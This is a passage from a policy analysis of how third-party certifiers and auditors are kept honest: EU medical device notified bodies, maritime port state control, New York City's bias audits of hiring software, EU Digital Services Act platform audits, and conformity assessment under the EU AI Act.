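The last two rules are aimed at shopping around. In the earlier illustration, a body that knew 13 others had refused a device would have a strong reason to examine it more closely. But the rules don't stop a maker from going straight to the most lenient body. Only the inspections of notified bodies can address that problem.

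Only about 20 notified bodies had qualified by May 2021, when the new rules took full effect. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the regulation and issued 1,990 certificates. Certificates under the old rules were due to expire by May 27, 2024, according to an Austrian ruling published by JUSLINE. Hospitals risked losing devices that worked well because notified bodies didn't have time to review the paperwork.

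In March 2023, the EU extended the deadline for makers that applied in time to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. Patients could therefore keep receiving devices approved under the system the reform was meant to replace. The extension was probably sensible, since a shortage of pacemakers is also dangerous, but it shows how hard it is to enforce a strict standard without enough qualified assessors.

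About 50 bodies had qualified by 2025, but makers still complained of cost and delay. In December 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, partly by removing the five-year limit on certificates. Parliament and the member governments had to approve the change. Fewer routine renewals would free assessors to review new devices, but assessors would also lose a regular chance to catch mistaken approvals.

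The evidence that the reform made certificates harder to get is much stronger than the evidence that it made devices safer. To show that devices became safer, someone would have to compare failure rates for similar devices approved under the two systems, which is difficult because the older devices have had more time to fail.

### Flags, societies and ports

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it. This flag state is responsible for ensuring that the ship meets international safety rules, but an owner can often register a ship in a country where it has almost no other connection. Most flag states leave much of the surveying to classification societies, private bodies that inspect a ship's structure and machinery. The owner usually chooses and pays the society.

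An owner can therefore shop for both a flag and a classification society. Under port state control, however, other countries can inspect a visiting ship whatever its flag, and detain a dangerous one until the owner repairs it. Without that right, they would be in much the same position as an EU state that had to accept any CE mark.

European maritime authorities coordinate these inspections through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), which dates from 1982 and also includes Canada. It sorts flags into white, grey and black lists, using inspections and detentions over three years. The method starts from the assumption that 7% of inspections will end in detention, and asks whether a flag's record is too good or too bad to put down to chance. For N inspections, the limits are

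0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93))

A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the black list, and one below the lower limit goes on the white list. The formula gives these results:

| Inspections in three years | Detentions allowed on the white list | Detentions that put a flag on the black list |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Too few inspections to qualify | 5 or more |
| 100 | 2 or fewer | 12 or more |
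| 1,000 | 56 or fewer | 84 or more |

This is fairer to small flags than comparing raw percentages, since three detentions in 30 inspections could easily be bad luck. Flags can change lists, as Panama, one of the world's largest registers, did in 2023 when it dropped from white to grey. The lists also depend on how strict the inspectors are, as do the deficiency rates of American audit firms.

The lists affect how often ships are inspected. The Paris MoU gives each ship a risk rating based partly on the records of its flag, its classification society and the company that runs it. High-risk ships face an inspection every five to six months, and low-risk ships every two to three years. Ships with flags on the grey or black list can also lose access to the region's ports after repeated detentions.

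Leniency then costs the owner money. Suppose a lax flag and society save an owner $50,000 a year in repairs but move the ship from low to high risk, raising its inspections from about 0.4 to about 2.2 a year. If each extra inspection costs more than about $28,000 on average, including delays and the chance of detention, the owner loses more than the lax certificate saves. This calculation doesn't apply to a ship that rarely visits these ports.

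Some owners seem to respond to inspections by changing certifier. In *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, Cariou and Wolff (2011) linked poor inspection results to later changes of flag and classification society, as one would expect if owners were escaping scrutiny. However, owners also tend to sell ships in poor condition, and a new owner may change the flag for tax or financing reasons. The pattern is therefore stronger evidence that substandard ships keep changing certifiers than that their owners always do so to find a more lenient one.

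Classification societies have tried to limit this themselves. The leading ones belong to an international association whose rules require a ship changing societies to deal with overdue repairs demanded by its old society. This requirement works like the disclosure of earlier refusals in the device rules, but an owner can still go to a society outside the association.

### Two oil spills and two classification societies

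The tanker Erika, sailing under the Maltese flag, broke up off Brittany in December 1999. The year before, it had switched from Bureau Veritas, a French classification society, to RINA, the Italian company that later certified the Karachi factory. French courts convicted RINA, the oil company Total and others of a pollution offense and held them liable for about €200 million in damages. In September 2012, the Cour de cassation upheld RINA's conviction and rejected its claim to the flag state's immunity.

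The Prestige, a Bahamian-flagged tanker, sank off northwestern Spain in November 2002. Spain sued the ship's classification society, the American Bureau of Shipping, in New York and lost in August 2012, less than a month before the Erika ruling. The federal appeals court found that Spain had not produced enough evidence of recklessness, so it did not decide whether a society could ever owe damages to a coastal state for reckless work.

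The two spills show that a classification society could not tell in advance what a bad survey would cost it, since that depended partly on where the oil came ashore and where the victims sued. They don't show that France is stricter with certifiers than the United States, because the ships, the societies that surveyed them and the evidence against each society all differed. The PIP litigation is a better comparison because the audits were the same, although even there the courts had different evidence before them.

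### Who can stop the shopping

Device makers and shipowners could both gain from a lenient certifier because other countries honored its certificates. In both cases, the pressure against this came from the authorities that controlled access to the ports or markets these companies needed. A shipowner can register a ship almost anywhere but needs access to a Dutch port to unload in Rotterdam, and a device maker that wants to reach European patients needs a certifier that the EU still recognizes.

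The EU's remedy was to check the certifiers, so it could keep accepting their certificates without repeating each assessment. But many certifiers failed to qualify or qualified slowly, and products had to wait. Port inspectors check the ships themselves, which requires far fewer approvals in advance. However, an inspector who spends a day on board cannot see everything a full survey would reveal, and many ships sail for months between inspections.

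Port inspections also depend on the defect being present when the inspector looks. A cracked hull is still cracked when the ship reaches the next port, whereas PIP could change its gel before the auditors arrived. When a company can hide a defect this way, border checks are a poor substitute for a certifier that visits unannounced and compares what the company buys with what it makes.

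## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing its law on hiring software, becoming the first place in the world to enforce a requirement for bias audits of commercial AI systems. The results have been poor, and weak enforcement is only one of the reasons. Employers can often avoid an audit altogether by deciding that the law does not cover them, whereas device makers and shipowners can look for a lenient certifier but still have to use one.

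### What the law requires

Local Law 144 of 2021 covers automated employment decision tools, which use machine learning, statistics or AI to score, rank or classify candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law took effect on January 1, 2023, and enforcement began on July 5, 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

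The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance to the next stage, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio well below 0.8 and keep using the tool.

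The auditor cannot work for the employer or the software vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop or use the tool. But the employer hires the auditor, and the city does not approve or license auditors. This arrangement is grade 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. Grade 2 covers audits by a separate organization that is appointed and paid by the organization being audited.

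*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) lists penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, one violation lasting a year could cost $547,500, though the law does not specify whether each tool, applicant or job posting counts as a separate violation. Enforcement relies on complaints, and the law gives job seekers no right to sue over a missing audit.

### Why nobody can count the missing audits

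In the fall of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

The students spent at most 30 minutes on each employer and did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed well-hidden reports and any notices sent to applicants. But the researchers drew their sample from a list to which they had added employers already known to have posted audits, so the share among all the city's employers could well have been lower.

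Outsiders cannot see how recruiters weigh the tools' scores, so the study does not show that about 95% of these employers broke the law. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. If two employers used identical software, one might need an audit and the other might not, depending on how much weight their recruiters gave the score.

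Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". A missing audit might mean that the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, is still looking for an auditor, or has an audit it does not want to publish. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, which is legal and may be what some supporters of the law wanted.

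### What auditors told researchers

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Several blamed the law's narrow scope on lobbying by vendors and large employers. Civil society groups had asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry groups wanted to keep the test, and the city kept it.

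Auditors also had trouble getting data. The law applies to employers, but vendors usually hold the data, and some refused to share it or cited confidentiality agreements. One auditor admitted that it would be very easy to choose rows of a client's data that gave "stellar results", but said they would never do this. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city prohibits. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were men.

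There was little agreement on independence either. Some employers had another department do the audit, which seems to break the city's rule against auditors who work for the employer. Many auditors examined companies they already worked with, and several also sold them advice. To protect independence, American law bars the auditors of listed companies from selling their clients certain other services. But one interviewee argued that working closely with clients improved the clients' data and allowed a better audit, which is plausible when clients keep such poor records.

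These interviews are good evidence that the problems exist, but they don't show how common the problems are, because the researchers sent 42 invitations and some auditors with published reports declined. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) finds similar gaps in the rules themselves, which largely let auditors decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

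### Why employers might hide a bad result

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But people in the audit industry told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fell below that threshold. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that included ratios below 0.8, although the employer may have stopped using the tool.

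Publishing a bad ratio can help someone bring a discrimination case. In 2023, a company paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that rejected older applicants. If a published ratio adds five percentage points to the chance of a settlement that size, publishing costs the employer about $18,000 on average. Withholding the audit costs about $5,500 on average if the chance of the maximum $547,500 fine is 1%. Publishing would be cheaper only if the chance of that fine exceeded 3.3%.

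Selective publication could also mislead readers even if every auditor were honest. If half of all tools have an impact ratio below 0.8, and employers publish 20% of the audits of those tools but 90% of the rest, then about 82% of published audits will show a ratio of 0.8 or higher.

In a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is more consistent with the earlier figure than it looks, because a full audit can include 23 ratios. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about 41% of full audits would include at least one. The newer figure makes it harder to argue that employers hide every bad result, but it does not show how many they hide.

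### What a good ratio leaves out

Many tools give applicants a score instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median, but employers usually interview far fewer than half of their applicants. An invented example with 200 applicants shows how much this can matter:

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
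| Score above the median | 52 | 48 | 0.92 |
| Among the 20 highest scores | 14 | 6 | 0.43 |

If the employer interviews only the top 20, women are less than half as likely as men to get an interview, but the required audit reports a reassuring impact ratio of 0.92.

The data are often incomplete too. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the earlier example, where 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men advanced, suppose there were 50 more applicants of unknown sex. If they were all women, the true impact ratio for women would be 0.53 if none of them advanced and 1.2 if all of them did. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. The figure falls to 28% if the missing applicants have the same demographic mix as the others.

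Auditors can use test data when an employer has too little data of its own, and 16% of the audit reports used it. In some of these, a random-number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores tend to give every group an impact ratio near 1, regardless of how the real tool scores applicants. An employer using a tool for the first time can also rely on an audit that uses only other employers' data.

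Even when these audits follow the rules, they are weak evidence that a tool is fair. One auditor nevertheless declared that tools "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, and some of the researchers who conducted the interview study had commented on the draft rules. But *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), written by two people who work for an audit firm, also discusses limits in the required metrics and the reliability of the data.

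### The State Comptroller's check

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city had received two complaints in two years.

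This does not show that employers were complying, because the city asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know. The state auditors made 12 test calls to 311, the city's general help line, and criticized how the city handled complaints.

The city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, a count that also appears in RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). If all 17 were real, the city had caught about 6% of them. Some may not have been violations, since the state auditors worked from the same vague definition, but differences of interpretation alone can't easily explain a gap this large.

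According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or post an audit. A regulator most needs to find these employers, but if it relies on complaints and public postings, it will mostly find those that have already made some effort to comply.

The review made 13 recommendations, and the city committed to adopting most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these bias audits, so it has a commercial reason to tell employers that stricter enforcement is coming.

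### A more aggressive regulator in 2026

Since the review, the department has gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given it more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients in November, lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities, advises companies to inventory their hiring tools, and says that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. Wright and colleagues had written that Local Law 144 itself gave the department no power to investigate proactively, so enforcement may depend heavily on whether the commissioner can use this general subpoena power to find out how employers use their tools.

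The city's enforcers must divide their attention among hiring audits, pricing, subscriptions and customer service. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025, and a bigger budget is not yet evidence that employers who skip an audit will be penalized.

New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research on how these tools affect employees, and New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls for stronger AI governance. Neither changes which tools need an audit or what the auditor must calculate.

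### Enforcement, definition or metric

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, published the interview findings for policymakers and concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust audit system that made hiring fairer. Weak enforcement, the narrow definition and the uninformative metric probably all contributed, but they explain different parts of the failure.

Weak enforcement best explains why employers could fail to post a required audit or notice without being penalized. The Comptroller's comparison is the strongest evidence for this, because only the inspectors differed, while the companies and the law were the same. Weak enforcement may also help explain why Gerchick and colleagues could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, even though the law requires a new audit every year that an employer uses the tool.

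The narrow definition probably explains many of the other missing audits. The survey replies and the interviews both suggest this, but there were only 26 replies, and employers have an incentive to say they are exempt. Nobody knows how many of these claims would survive an investigation, so it is impossible to say how much of the shortfall comes from the definition and how much from the city's failure to challenge employers who misuse it.

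Neither problem explains why the audits that employers did publish reveal so little about bias. The evidence about these audits is the most direct, because researchers could read the reports and see the missing data, the random scores and the use of the median. A city that fined every employer without an audit would get many more reports with the same defects. The reports might even be worse, because the penalties fall on employers and no public body inspects the auditors, as in Gujarat before the reform.

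New York has not tried strong enforcement, so it is poor evidence on whether such enforcement makes AI audits credible. Levine's department may soon provide a better test. If the definition stays the same and many more employers post audits after the first fines, weak enforcement was probably a large part of the problem. Checking whether those audits are credible would still require rerunning a sample of them with complete data and the cutoffs that employers actually use.

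## Audits of large online platforms in the European Union

The European Union backs its audits of online platforms with much larger penalties than New York does. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Each of these platforms must have an outside audit every year that covers the algorithms that recommend posts, moderate content and target advertisements. But the fines apply to the platforms, not the auditors, and no public body licenses the auditors or routinely inspects their work.

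### What the law requires

Article 37 of the DSA applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, who checks dozens of separate duties and any voluntary codes the platform has signed. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, sets out the rules meant to keep the auditor independent:

- Neither the auditor nor any firm in its network may have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months.
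- An auditor may not serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row.
- The fee may not depend on the result.

The platform must give the auditor the data and access to premises that the audit needs, and confidentiality rules may not prevent this. New York's auditors had no such right against software vendors. But a right of access does not remove the incentive to please a client. A ten-year limit is a weak safeguard, since Gujarat's three-year limit didn't stop auditors from inventing readings. The platform itself must verify its auditor's capabilities and independence, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*.

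The Commission added detailed rules in a delegated regulation adopted in October 2023 and published in 2024. Auditors must reach "reasonable assurance", which means being confident enough to state that the platform complies. Under the weaker standard of limited assurance, an auditor states only that it found no sign of a serious problem. For each duty, the auditor must give a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", or explain why it could not reach one.

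A negative conclusion on any one duty makes the overall opinion negative. If a platform has 75 duties, each with an independent 3% chance of a negative conclusion, the overall opinion will be negative about 90% of the time. Readers therefore learn very little from the overall opinion and need to look at the individual duties.

### The published audits

Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. The table, based on Zornetta's data, lists the services' auditors and the number of duties on which each auditor reached no conclusion.

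| Auditor | Services audited | No conclusion because of a Commission investigation | No conclusion because of insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY | Apple's App Store, Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Snapchat and five Google services | 28 | 0 |
| Deloitte | Bing, Booking.com, LinkedIn, Zalando | 0 | 55 |
| KPMG | AliExpress, Amazon, TikTok | 25 | 0 |
| FTI Consulting | X | 0 | 2 |
| Holistic AI | Wikipedia | 0 | 0 |

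Deloitte's four clients account for 55 of the 57 cases of insufficient evidence. The more likely explanation is that audit firms differ in how much evidence they require before reaching a conclusion. Deloitte's clients may instead have kept worse records than other platforms, but it would be a surprising coincidence if none of the 13 services audited by EY and KPMG had the same problem. If the firms' requirements do differ, one firm might find a platform compliant with a duty where another would find the evidence insufficient.

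KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds. KPMG carries out these audits itself, so it has an interest in showing that they work. Among the duties on which auditors reached a conclusion, the results improved:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In the second round, 19 of 23 services still received a negative overall opinion. Stripchat's was positive, Snapchat's was positive with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. Two more services, Temu and XNXX, had not published a report by December 2025.

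The counts of negative results are uncertain. In Zornetta's data for 2024, about 3% of the duties judged were "not compliant", while KPMG's figure for negative results was 11%. Zornetta also uses a "partly compliant" category, which does not exist in the regulation, so much of the gap may come from how each analysis classified mixed results.

The improvement is weak evidence that platforms behaved better. The percentages leave out duties that auditors did not judge, so a platform looks better if its auditor does not judge its weakest areas. A platform's results could also change sharply from one year to the next. Wikipedia's auditor passed it on all 77 of its duties in 2024, but in 2025 the same auditor gave it the highest share of negative conclusions. KPMG's method exaggerates the change somewhat, because Wikipedia's 2025 report gave one conclusion per article of the law and KPMG applied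 it to every duty in that article. Even so, a change in how the auditor worked seems more likely than Wikipedia going from the best of these services to the worst in a year.

### How the auditors tested, and against what

An auditor can test a platform's results, for instance by checking a sample of decisions to remove posts. It can also test the controls meant to produce good results, such as approval steps and quality checks. Most auditors in the first round mainly used sampling. Zornetta nevertheless found that they relied heavily on the platforms' own documents and processes, with little sign of independent testing. Few systematically compared a platform's public reports on content moderation with its entries in the Commission's database, though this could have exposed errors in either.

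Most auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than financial accounts. FTI instead used standards from an association of information systems auditors. In X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), FTI defined reasonable assurance as comfort "short of a guarantee but considered adequate given the likely benefits achieved". This is much looser than being able to affirm that the platform complies. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on a single duty about influencer advertising and also found significant variation in how the reports documented compliance.

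Auditors have complained that the law lacks criteria to test against. Their industry body, the European Contact Group, raised this with the Commission while the delegated regulation was still a draft. Some duties are easy to check, such as publishing a contact address. But platforms must also identify "systemic risks" to elections, public health or fundamental rights and take reasonable measures against them, and there are no settled benchmarks for deciding whether they have done enough. KPMG still saw a need for more guidance on the systemic risk duties after the second round of audits.

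In practice, the platforms define the benchmarks they are audited against. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), the second audit of X, makes X responsible for interpreting the requirements and "developing benchmarks, as needed". It also warns that different acceptable benchmarks could produce materially different results. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found some value in the reports that disclosed these benchmarks, since outsiders can then at least criticize them. But a platform can honestly meet the benchmarks it wrote and still fall short of what the law intended.

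The complaint is fair for the risk duties and partly explains how auditors handled them. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether the platform had a documented process. For example, a platform must assess risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them, and at least three audits recommended a clearer internal policy on when to do this. The auditors did not say in those recommendations that a particular launch should have had an assessment, which would have required them to decide what counts as critical.

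Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional audit firms might standardize audits in ways that eliminate the more ambitious methods researchers had developed. The first reports on systemic risk suggest this worry was reasonable.

### Silence during investigations

The European Contact Group, whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advised auditors that in many cases they should not reach a conclusion on a duty the Commission was already investigating. It explained that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

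In the first round, this left AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok without conclusions on systemic risk. FTI, which audited X, did not follow the advice and judged X's compliance with the duties that the Commission had been investigating since December 2023. It gave X a negative conclusion on systemic risk, partly because X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithms affected those risks. No other auditor gave any platform a negative conclusion on systemic risk.

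X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the open investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld its conclusion on all ten duties under investigation. All 51 conclusions that BDO reached after testing were positive or positive with comments. For another 14 duties, BDO assessed only the design of X's procedures, because nothing had happened that year to put them to use.

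FTI gave X nine negative conclusions. A year later, a new auditor, BDO, gave X a pass on six of those points, with or without comments, and did not judge the other three. X may have fixed some of the problems, but no second auditor rechecked the same evidence, so readers cannot tell how much of the change was due to X and how much to the switch to BDO.

BDO still gave X an overall negative opinion because of the ten missing conclusions. EY faced the same difficulty at Facebook and Instagram but gave no overall opinion. The difference lay in how the auditors reported missing conclusions, but a reader who saw only the headline results might think that X had done worse than Facebook.

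Auditors are sometimes right to decline to give a conclusion, since they should not claim reasonable assurance without enough evidence. But an investigation does not stop an auditor from testing whether a feature works. Albert cites a legal scholar, Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the law allows auditors to decline because of an investigation. As of December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed the question.

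### The auditors' opinions and the Commission's findings on X

On December 5, 2025, the Commission found that X had broken three of its duties under the DSA. It fined X €120 million and gave it 60 to 90 working days to respond to the findings, according to European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) covers conduct during both audit periods, so it can serve as a check on the auditors:

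| Duty | FTI, August 2023 to August 2024 | BDO, August 2024 to June 2025 | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not deceiving users through the design of the service (Article 25(1)) | Negative | No conclusion | Breach |
| Providing a public, searchable database of advertisements (Article 39) | Positive on one part, positive with comments on two | No conclusion | Breach |
| Giving researchers access to public data (Article 40(12)) | Positive | No conclusion | Breach |

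FTI therefore agreed with the Commission on one duty and disagreed on two, while BDO was silent on all three.

Even where FTI and the Commission agreed that X had failed a duty, they identified different problems. The Commission objected mainly to X's "verified" checkmark, which any paying user could get. It thought the checkmark misled people about who was behind an account. In its summary, FTI instead criticized X for having no proper process for finding manipulative designs.

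The law requires the advertising database to be available through an application programming interface (API), which lets researchers' software query it directly. FTI tried the API and got an error message. It reported that the function "was not tested successfully", yet its conclusion was positive with comments. The Commission wrote that this failed test alone pointed to a breach, and the API was still malfunctioning when Commission staff tried it in February 2025.

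FTI also reached an unqualified positive conclusion about the contents of the database. The Commission found that the database left out the advertisements themselves and only linked to them. An auditor could have run much the same test as a researcher did in a study that the Commission cited. The researcher drew a random sample of 250 advertisements that X had shown to users in France and found that only 58% of them appeared in the database's search results.

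Vague criteria can't explain these results. People can disagree about what makes a tool "searchable", but the law plainly requires an API, and FTI knew that it had not managed to use one. On access for researchers, FTI and the Commission seem to have looked at different things. FTI approved X on the basis of X's internal processes, according to commentary that Zornetta quotes, whereas the Commission examined what happened to researchers who applied. The Commission concluded that X read the eligibility rules too narrowly, set data limits too low and banned researchers from collecting public posts automatically.

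This sample covers only one platform and three duties, and X disputed all three findings. The Commission pursues cases where it suspects a breach, so the comparison can reveal when an auditor wrongly passed a platform but is unlikely to reveal when an auditor wrongly failed one.

The Commission had also adopted preliminary findings against X on all three duties in July 2024, about six weeks before FTI finished its audit. FTI may have followed the Commission on deceptive design, which would make their agreement less impressive. But FTI had the same warning about the other two duties, which makes its positive conclusions on them harder to excuse.

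Few other cases allow this kind of comparison. By KPMG's count in January 2026, the Commission had opened 15 investigations under the DSA and closed three, two with binding commitments from the company and one with a fine. The first round also offers little to compare for the other platforms under investigation on systemic risk, because their auditors had reached no conclusion.

### Whether fines on platforms discipline the auditors

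Large fines could make a platform want a strict auditor. If an audit finds a breach before the Commission does, the platform can fix it, and a negative conclusion costs far less than a €120 million fine. The data offer some support for this. In 2024, 84% of overall opinions were negative, yet only two of the 19 platforms changed auditors the following year, so most auditors evidently could report failures without losing the client.

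However, most of these failures concerned narrower matters than systemic risk, and FTI, the only firm that failed a platform on systemic risk, lost that client, X. X may have dropped FTI for reasons other than its conclusions. The loss also did not shut FTI out of the market. AliExpress, the other platform that changed auditors, appears to have moved from KPMG to FTI, since Zornetta lists FTI as the author of AliExpress's December 2025 report.

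Auditors risk little by doing a bad audit. In the earlier formula, an auditor who hides a problem risks an official sanction, damages and a loss of reputation. The Commission contradicted FTI on two duties but addressed its decision only to X's companies and Elon Musk. BDO states in its report that, as far as the law permits, it accepts no responsibility to anyone but X. The main remaining risk is to reputation, which matters a good deal to a large audit firm but suffers only if someone exposes the mistake.

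A Commission investigation makes it much more likely that an auditor's wrong pass will be exposed, because the Commission will eventually publish its own findings. A fail, meanwhile, may still upset the client. Most auditors reached no conclusion, which avoids both risks. Strong enforcement against platforms therefore does seem to have influenced auditors, but mainly by making them less likely to reach a conclusion on the duties that the Commission was investigating.

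In its decision, the Commission said that it need not take an audit's conclusion at face value, but it cited FTI's failed API test and its criticism of the search tool as evidence against X. The details of the audit were more reliable than its conclusions, so readers willing to go through hundreds of pages can still learn from it. However, using these details as evidence also gives platforms a reason to prefer auditors who write down less.

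Public inspection of auditors would address this problem more directly than a larger fine on platforms. Albert reports that in November 2025 the British regulator of company audits fined BDO £6.5 million over faked audit evidence, in a case unrelated to X. The case shows that a regulator with access to an auditor's files can find and punish bad work. FTI's failed API test became public only because FTI chose to mention it in its report.

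## Outside assessment under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, most high-risk AI systems will be assessed by the companies that make them. The Act requires an outside assessor mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need one, such as many medical devices. The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, but the Act does not require them to hire an outside auditor.

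### What is in force

The dates below follow the July 2026 amendments, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* summarizes.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Designation and supervision of notified bodies | In force since August 2, 2025 |
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2, 2025 |
| Commission's power to investigate and fine those developers | In force since August 2, 2026 |
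| Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Scheduled for December 2, 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI inside regulated products | Scheduled for August 2, 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, acknowledges that technical standards and national arrangements for conformity assessment were both late. The Act's outside assessments of high-risk systems can therefore be judged only on their design.

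### Who assesses which system

A conformity assessment checks, before sale, that a system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. The Act lists eight areas in which AI systems can count as high-risk, and it also covers AI that performs a safety function in certain products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows who does the assessment:

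| System | Assessor |
|---|---|
| Biometric system that fully follows official standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers |
| Biometric system without such standards, or following only part of them | A notified body |
| The other seven areas, including hiring, education and credit | The developer |
| AI inside a regulated product | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |

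Outside assessment of biometric systems is compulsory mainly when there are no official standards to assess against, and optional once they exist. This is a sensible check on developers who have to interpret the law for themselves, but without standards the assessor has to interpret it too.

The 2026 amendments clarify that adding high-risk AI to a product does not automatically require assessment by a notified body. If the product's own law lets a manufacturer assess the product itself when it follows official standards, the manufacturer can still do so, provided it also follows standards covering all of the AI requirements.

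The EU will let developers of hiring software assess it themselves, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. New York, by contrast, requires an outside audit but has rarely acted against employers who skip it.

Penalties like these could make a developer's own declaration somewhat informative. In the earlier illustration, a reader starts out 70% confident that a system is safe. If all developers of safe systems and 90% of developers of unsafe ones declare compliance, a declaration raises the reader's confidence only to 72%. If the fear of fines cuts that 90% to 50%, a declaration raises confidence to 82%, still well below the 92% justified by a pass from the strict auditor.

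A developer can also decide that a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The developer must document its reasoning and enter the system in a public database, and it cannot use the exemption if the system profiles people. An authority can reopen the decision and fine a developer that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. If someone checks the database, this is a better design than New York's, which lets employers exempt themselves without telling anyone.

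The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without new legislation. It must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

### How a notified body gets and keeps its status

A would-be notified body applies to the authority in its country. If that authority approves it, the Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object, or two months if the body has no certificate from a national accreditation agency. The body must be independent of the developer and its competitors, may not do consultancy work that could compromise its judgment, and needs liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability.

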